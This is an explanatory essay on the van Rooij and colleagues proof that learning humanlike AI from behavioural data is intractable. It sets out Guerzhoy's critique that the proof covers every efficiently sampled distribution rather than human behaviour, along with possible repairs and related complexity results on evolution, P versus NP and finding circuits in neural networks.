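The proof by van Rooij and colleagues assumes that a suitable program exists and concerns only the effort of finding it. They do not claim that cognition is something other than computation, or that a thinking machine is impossible in principle. They also allow that narrow systems may be feasible, such as a chess program, which works on a fixed board with a small set of rules.

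The theorem is also limited to engineers whose only information about people comes from samples of their behaviour. Ingenia may process the samples however she likes, but someone who started with a correct theory of how the mind works would be solving a different problem. The broader claim in the abstract, that *creating* systems with humanlike cognition is intractable, follows from the theorem only if every practical way to create such a system amounts to learning from behaviour.

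The paper's title refers to an older use of AI. In 1983 Herbert Simon wrote that the field had two goals: to make computers do smart things so that people don't have to, and to simulate people to find out how they work. For decades psychologists published models of human thought in AI journals. Van Rooij and colleagues want to revive the second goal, but without a belief they call makeism. All makeists think building a mind would be enough to explain it, and some also think we can't explain a mind without building one. All of them assume that building one is feasible, an assumption van Rooij and colleagues find in Simon's 1957 prediction that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

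They recommend using computer science to work out what a theory implies, including whether it is tractable, as van Rooij does for theories of analogy. Simulations are also useful, as long as researchers treat them as thought experiments about how a mechanism could work, not as evidence of how the brain works.

One reason for this caution is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as with Marr's cash registers, so a program that imitated people perfectly might work quite differently from a mind. This is a good argument against treating an AI system as a theory of cognition, and it would hold even if the Ingenia theorem were false or irrelevant to real AI.

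### The 2026 restatement

In 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the argument for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They use it to challenge the intuition that a system's behaviour will converge on human behaviour if engineers train it on enough human data. They also warn against treating AI systems as minds, treating them as theories of the mind, and trying to automate cognitive science.

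Only the first warning depends mainly on the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest say that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. They conclude that psychologists who replace human participants with AI systems are studying decoys.

The proof does not support a comparison as specific as the one with the sun. If learning took 2ⁿ steps, a computer that carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about five billion years for situations of 117 bits, roughly the time the sun has left. But the theorem excludes only polynomial time, and some methods that are slower than polynomial are still fast on inputs of this size. For example, a method that took n^(log₂ n) steps would finish in less than a millisecond on the same computer at n = 117. Showing that learning would take longer than the life of the sun requires a stronger conjecture about how fast the difficulty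 grows, and an estimate of how large n is for human situations.

Elsewhere, van Rooij and Guest make more careful claims than those in the 2024 paper. In a footnote to the preprint, they explain that, by the theorem, AI systems cannot predict human performance "in a domain-general sense", though they may predict or mimic it on well-defined tasks. They also write in the preprint that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably. In the published text, they change this to "cannot realistically" and limit the claim to approximation that is both reliable and domain-general. The revised claim is closer to what van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove, and it allows an AI system to match people closely in a particular experiment. Such a match wouldn't show that the system can replace the participants, since it may stop matching them when the experiment changes.

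The argument against treating AI systems as theories relies instead on the difference between predicting and explaining. People used tables to predict the tides long before they knew that the moon's gravity causes them, but the tables didn't explain the tides. Van Rooij and Guest think a neural network can likewise predict what people will do without explaining it. They add that a match between a network's internal activity and brain data doesn't make the network an explanation either, because one could find similar correlations between the parts of a digital clock and an analogue one.

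Finally, van Rooij and Guest argue that cognitive science can't be automated because generating theories is "provably intractable". They cite the Ingenia theorem and the 2021 work on Dr Conjectura. The 2021 result holds only for some scientific languages, so it supports a narrower claim. Instead of automation, they recommend slow theoretical work in which scientists propose theories, expect many to be badly wrong, and analyse how much each can explain.

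## Does the proof show that humanlike AI is intractable to learn?

Guerzhoy argues that the proof doesn't show that humanlike AI is intractable to learn. He thinks van Rooij and colleagues proved that a much more general problem is intractable, and that their conclusion about people doesn't follow. His critique came out as a preprint in 2024 and appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof.

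### Two meanings of D

When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr Ingenia's task, the distribution D describes what people do in different situations, and her learning method has to succeed on samples of that behaviour. But in the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, whether or not it describes human behaviour.

The meaning changes when the proof runs Ingenia's method on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, the problem of telling whether some short program predicts a bit perfectly or none does noticeably better than a coin toss. Suppose a company has a fast learning method that it promises will work only on human behaviour, and we give it the encrypted bits from the earlier example. A short program containing the key predicts them all, so the right answer is that a perfect program exists. But the method may return a useless program, and we would then wrongly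 answer that no good program exists. We have not solved Perfect-vs-Chance, so there is no contradiction, and the company's method may still exist.

The proof reaches a contradiction only if the assumed learning method works on any distribution it is given. According to Guerzhoy, the proof's appendix requires a mechanism that learns "regardless of the distribution", and he accepts that the proof can go through under that definition. The formal statement of AI-by-Learning also lists the distribution as part of the input, so the theorem itself can stand. But it rules out only a fast method that succeeds on *every* efficiently sampled distribution. It does not show that no fast method succeeds on the distribution of human behaviour, which the conclusion about AI requires.

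Guerzhoy adds that, on the broad reading, "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name, because the problem is the general one of learning a tractable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some tractable functions can't be learned efficiently. The theorem is slightly stronger than this comparison suggests. The older results about learning programs in general usually assume that secure encryption exists, while Hirahara's result needs only the weaker assumption NP ⊄ BPP, although this doesn't connect the theorem with people.

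The switch also affects the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that their result is a reliable lower bound on how hard it is for real engineers to make humanlike AI from human data. Their reason is that they give Ingenia perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but did not rule out having made it harder in others. Requiring her to cope with every distribution could make it far harder.

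### The same proof about photographs

Guerzhoy tests the argument by applying it to image classification. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. In this version of the argument, each situation is an ImageNet photograph written as a string of bits, each behaviour is a label, and "correct" replaces "humanlike". The proof needs no other changes, because the only fact it uses about D is that a computer can sample it efficiently. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to classify them in 2012.

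Guerzhoy admits that, in theory, the ImageNet task could be intractable and someone could still have solved it. He therefore adds the example of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is certainly tractable. A method can compute the average for each labelled example and put a threshold between the two groups. The argument would imply that this task is intractable too.

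Domain generality plays no part in the proof. Its hard cases have only two behaviours, 0 and 1, and can follow a single fixed rule for choosing between them. This weakens a reply that a defender could make, that ImageNet is narrow whereas human cognition is domain-general, though van Rooij and colleagues do allow that narrow systems may be feasible. If ImageNet is learnable because it is narrow, then learnability depends on a task's particular structure, as Guerzhoy argues. ImageNet's labels are also human behaviour, since people chose the labels by looking at the photographs.

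### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy does not claim that humanlike behaviour is learnable, and he thinks someone could at least try to prove that it isn't. One barrier is that such a proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour. We can rule out many distributions in advance because, for example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess and the scenes people see have the structure of natural images.

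The paper by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't prove that the distribution of human behaviour is almost arbitrary, as someone might argue from how varied that behaviour is. Guerzhoy says a proof that it is almost arbitrary in some interesting sense would be highly interesting. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues treat it as significant that they consider only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. The restriction is sensible, because human behaviour has this property if brains are efficient computers. But countless distributions unlike anything people do also have it, such as one in which the answer to every question is the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is practically impossible to reverse.

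Even a perfect description of human behaviour would not be enough to show that learning it is intractable, because a problem with a single fixed distribution is tractable in the technical sense if a solution exists. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program behaves as people do. If D is always the distribution of human behaviour and there is enough memory for that program, a method that ignores the data and prints the program solves the problem immediately. Nobody knows which program to print, but a problem counts as tractable if a fast method exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

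A repaired theorem would therefore have to cover a *class* of distributions, such as the behaviour of every possible human society. The class would have to include hard cases but contain only behaviour that counts as human. Guerzhoy makes a related point about satisfiability. The problem is NP-complete, but this doesn't make any particular formula hard to solve, and formulas whose conditions each involve at most two statements are always easy.

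#### Hard parts of human behaviour

Another possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms. If someone encrypts messages by hand, human behaviour includes the kind of data that the proof uses, and a learner might be unable to predict those data.

Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. People have limited working memory, so they often need pen and paper to carry out an algorithm. The procedure may be much easier to learn if the data include what they write down along the way, and the task may be unreasonable if the data leave it out. An extreme example is the one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message and used only once. No amount of computing power is enough to predict the encrypted text without the pad, but we learn nothing interesting about AI from this failure. People may also use only algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones.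 If the training data contained Python code for all of them, learning to use them as people do would very likely be tractable. Anyone who proposes this repair must therefore explain why the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters in itself.

Ingenia's standard is also so low that a program can meet it while doing no better than chance on a small set of hard situations. In the earlier example, chance was 5 per cent and her program had to be humanlike in 5.1 per cent of situations. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations involve encryption. A program that is humanlike in 5 per cent of those and 6 per cent of the rest scores 5.99 per cent overall and passes. A hard subset could therefore make the problem hard only if it covered nearly all of human behaviour or if the standard were higher.

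#### The learner's built-in assumptions

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that lead a learner to favour some patterns over others. No method can learn everything, but one with suitable biases can learn some structured functions well. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits photographs because a dog looks much the same on the left as on the right. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find good biases for training a humanlike system, but as far as he knows, nobody has proved that we can't.

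The blogger segyges makes a similar point about optimisation in *counting arguments and ai* before turning to the Ingenia theorem. Segyges argues that the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems, and are similar enough that a technique for one often works on others.

This is a good reason not to expect the worst case in practice, but the theorem isn't about random problems. In one of the two cases that a method has to tell apart, a short program predicts every bit perfectly. Identifying such a program doesn't take much data. For programs of at most 1,000 bits, about 70,000 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that any program that fits them all is right at least 99 per cent of the time. The difficulty is finding one that fits among about 2 × 10³⁰¹ candidates. Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up to human-level complexity would take astronomical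 amounts of both data and time, but their proof supports only the claim about time.

Behaviour that follows a simple rule is therefore learnable only if the learner can find that rule. Whether a learner can find the rules behind human behaviour is still an open question.

### The best available defence

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. In the main text of their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest restate the result without discussing his objection.

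The best available defence of the theorem is that it shows only that learning cognition from examples is intractable unless we make further assumptions, which is close to the reading that Neerlandistiek reported. Anyone who expects enough human data to produce a humanlike system should then say what makes human behaviour learnable. The assumption has to be about the behaviour, because restricting the models, for example to neural networks, does not avoid the theorem.

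On the narrower reading, the proof still rules out one argument that humanlike AI is "inevitable", namely that a sufficiently general learner would succeed whatever human behaviour turned out to be like. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that humanlike AI is inevitable. But the narrower reading does not support the claims that such AI is astronomically unlikely in the next few decades or that existing systems must be decoys.

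A bolder defence would appeal to how open-ended human thought is. Van Rooij and colleagues say that people can in principle have infinitely many thoughts and, with pen and paper, compute anything computable. But they use this to argue about which programs Ingenia's language should be able to express, not about what her data contain. Open-ended behaviour can also follow rules that are easy to find. For example, a few rules cover all of the infinitely many addition sums.

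Van Rooij could also reply, as she has to critics of worst-case analysis, that anyone who thinks the hard inputs never occur should analyse the narrower problem that excludes them. That is a fair request, but it applies as much to people who think human behaviour is hard to learn as to people who think it is easy. Her own method would next look for parameters that make the problem tractable, whereas the 2024 argument goes straight from the hardness proof to conclusions about AI. For learning from human behaviour, one such parameter might be the number of reasoning steps that people take without writing anything down.

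### Evolution, physics and P versus NP

A common objection is that humanlike intelligence can't be intractable to produce, because evolution produced it. Defenders of the proof can answer that evolution took eons and was not solving AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and Guest point out that existing AI systems, by contrast, took only hours, months or years to create.

The appeal to time is weak on its own. Four billion years is about 2⁵⁷ seconds. If 5 × 10³⁰ organisms, roughly the number of bacteria alive today, had each tried one possibility every second for all that time, they would have tried about 2¹⁵⁹ possibilities, far too few to search through 2²⁰⁰.

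The other, much better answer is that Ingenia has to match a particular pattern of behaviour using samples of it, whereas evolution had no samples of human behaviour and didn't need to produce humans. Any organism that reproduced successfully would do. So the existence of people doesn't contradict the theorem. But this answer means that humanlike minds can arise without anything learning from human behaviour. The broader claim that *creating* humanlike systems is intractable needs a separate argument, because engineers could also select programs by how well they achieve some goal, without comparing them with people.

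Guerzhoy (2026) takes the objection further in the workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. The paper sorts arguments for inherent limits on language models according to what each argument implies about human-level language.

| Kind of argument | Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No computer can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
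| Complexity | Producing it takes unrealistic resources | Jerry Fodor's argument that people would have to solve the frame problem, roughly that of working out what a change affects |
| Learnability | A computer could produce it efficiently, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The argument of van Rooij and colleagues |
| Representation | Language models can't represent what it requires | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" that stitch together word sequences |
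| Category error | Producing it is not a matter of computation | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone can't teach meaning |

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something else. The Ingenia theorem fits this category only loosely, because it concerns the time needed to find a program, not the amount of data. Guerzhoy credits van Rooij and colleagues for stating their argument formally, which made it possible to identify the flaw.

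Guerzhoy also questions whether such arguments may assume that P ≠ NP. He argues that if people arose through purely physical processes, and if producing creatures capable of human language is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Such an event might not surprise us, because only creatures that exist can wonder how they came about. Still, he would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of specialists do, than believe in an event that unlikely.

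This leaves out the possibility that a problem is intractable in general but easy in a particular instance, which Guerzhoy himself relies on when he discusses satisfiability. The origin of human language was one event, and P ≠ NP does not imply that it was hard to bring about. P = NP would not guarantee that it was easy either, because a polynomial running time such as n¹⁰⁰ grows too fast to be useful. His argument does challenge the view that every physical route to a humanlike mind takes exponential time in practice, but it does not affect the Ingenia theorem, which concerns only learning from samples of behaviour.

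### What AI performance can show

An AI system's success could not refute the Ingenia theorem, because the theorem concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex without limit, and every test uses situations of limited complexity. A method could work in every situation people will ever meet and still become infeasible in more complex ones. For the same reason, nobody can use the theorem alone to predict that a particular system will fail.

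Performance does matter for what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem, especially their claim that existing systems fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard. That claim is very unlikely to be true of human conversation. Suppose a situation is a remark of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, and a behaviour is a reply of up to 100 characters. Almost all random strings are gibberish, so the probability of producing a humanlike reply by chance is practically zero. If a program must beat chance by 1/n, it has to be humanlike only about 0.1 per cent of the time. A program that always replies "I don't know" would surely manage this without any training, since people might say that to far more than one remark in a thousand. They would probably say it at least as often as remarks became more complex.

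So when D really is human conversation, the problem as formally defined looks easy. A close imitation of people may still be hard to learn, but van Rooij and colleagues can't argue that it must be intractable because even a very rough one is. That argument requires the rough imitation to be hard for the same distribution.

A system can behave very differently from people on a task and still do much better than chance. In McCoy and colleagues' letter-counting test, GPT-4 did much worse when the answer was 29 than when it was 30. This is an important difference from people, who would probably do about equally well on both. But GPT-4's 17 per cent accuracy on 29 was well above the 2 per cent expected from random guessing between 1 and 50. The test used a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how current models would perform.

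Success on even a hundred tasks does not show that a system is domain-general either. Researchers would get more relevant evidence by measuring how much computation it takes to reach a fixed degree of humanlikeness as situations become longer and more varied. Steep growth would support van Rooij and colleagues' pessimism about practice, and slow growth would count against it. Neither result would show what happens beyond the range tested.

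### What each theorem covers

The theorems about circuits also rule out fast methods that are correct for every member of a class. The table compares what several theorems in this tradition cover with the conclusions people might draw from them.

| Problem proved hard | What a method must handle | Claim | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure mapping | Every pair of descriptions that the theory allows | People don't find the best mapping for all of them | Yes, if P ≠ NP and brains are limited to polynomial time |
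| Inferring an explanation from behaviour | Every data set, for some scientific languages | Nobody can automate cognitive science | Only for a language with its own hardness proof, and only for methods that must always succeed |
| Finding a small sufficient circuit | Every multi-layer perceptron | No fast method is right for all of them | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
| Finding a small sufficient circuit | Every multi-layer perceptron | Circuits in trained networks are hard to find | Not without evidence about trained networks |
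| AI-by-Learning | Every efficiently sampled distribution | Humanlike AI is intractable to learn from human behaviour | Not without evidence about human behaviour |

Worst-case reasoning works well against structure-mapping theory because the theory covers every pair of descriptions. If people can't find the best mapping for some pairs, the theory is too broad. AI engineers make no comparable claim. They hope to build systems that learn from human data, not from every distribution that a computer can sample, so a system's failure to learn encrypted bits would not contradict anything they believe.

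The circuit theorems avoid this problem because their hard cases belong to the class that the theorems are about. A network built by hand to encode a guest list is unusual, but it is still a multi-layer perceptron. The hard cases in the proof about humanlike AI are pairs of random strings and encrypted bits, which are not human behaviour.

The circuit query is NP-hard, but this doesn't show that circuits in a trained image classifier must be hard to find. Inferring that they must be would repeat the mistake that Guerzhoy identified. We could answer with a version of his ImageNet example, since Hadad and colleagues found circuits in small trained classifiers and proved that some of them were the smallest possible. Adolfi and colleagues mostly avoid the mistake, because they accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find. They come closest to making it when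 they suggest that worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world difficulty. However, they base that suggestion on experiments, whereas van Rooij and colleagues say they can derive their lower bound formally.

The gap is also easier to investigate for circuits than for AI-by-Learning. A researcher can take a trained network, state a query exactly and time the search for an answer. If the search is fast, the researcher can look for a measurable property of the network that explains why, then try to prove that the query is tractable for every network with that property. Nobody has a description of human behaviour precise enough to begin similar work on AI-by-Learning.

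The flaw in the argument about humanlike AI therefore does not affect the circuit theorems. Adolfi is an author of both papers, but the proofs start from different hard problems, and neither uses the other's result. Guerzhoy's objection would apply only if someone used the circuit theorems to argue that a particular trained network can't be interpreted.
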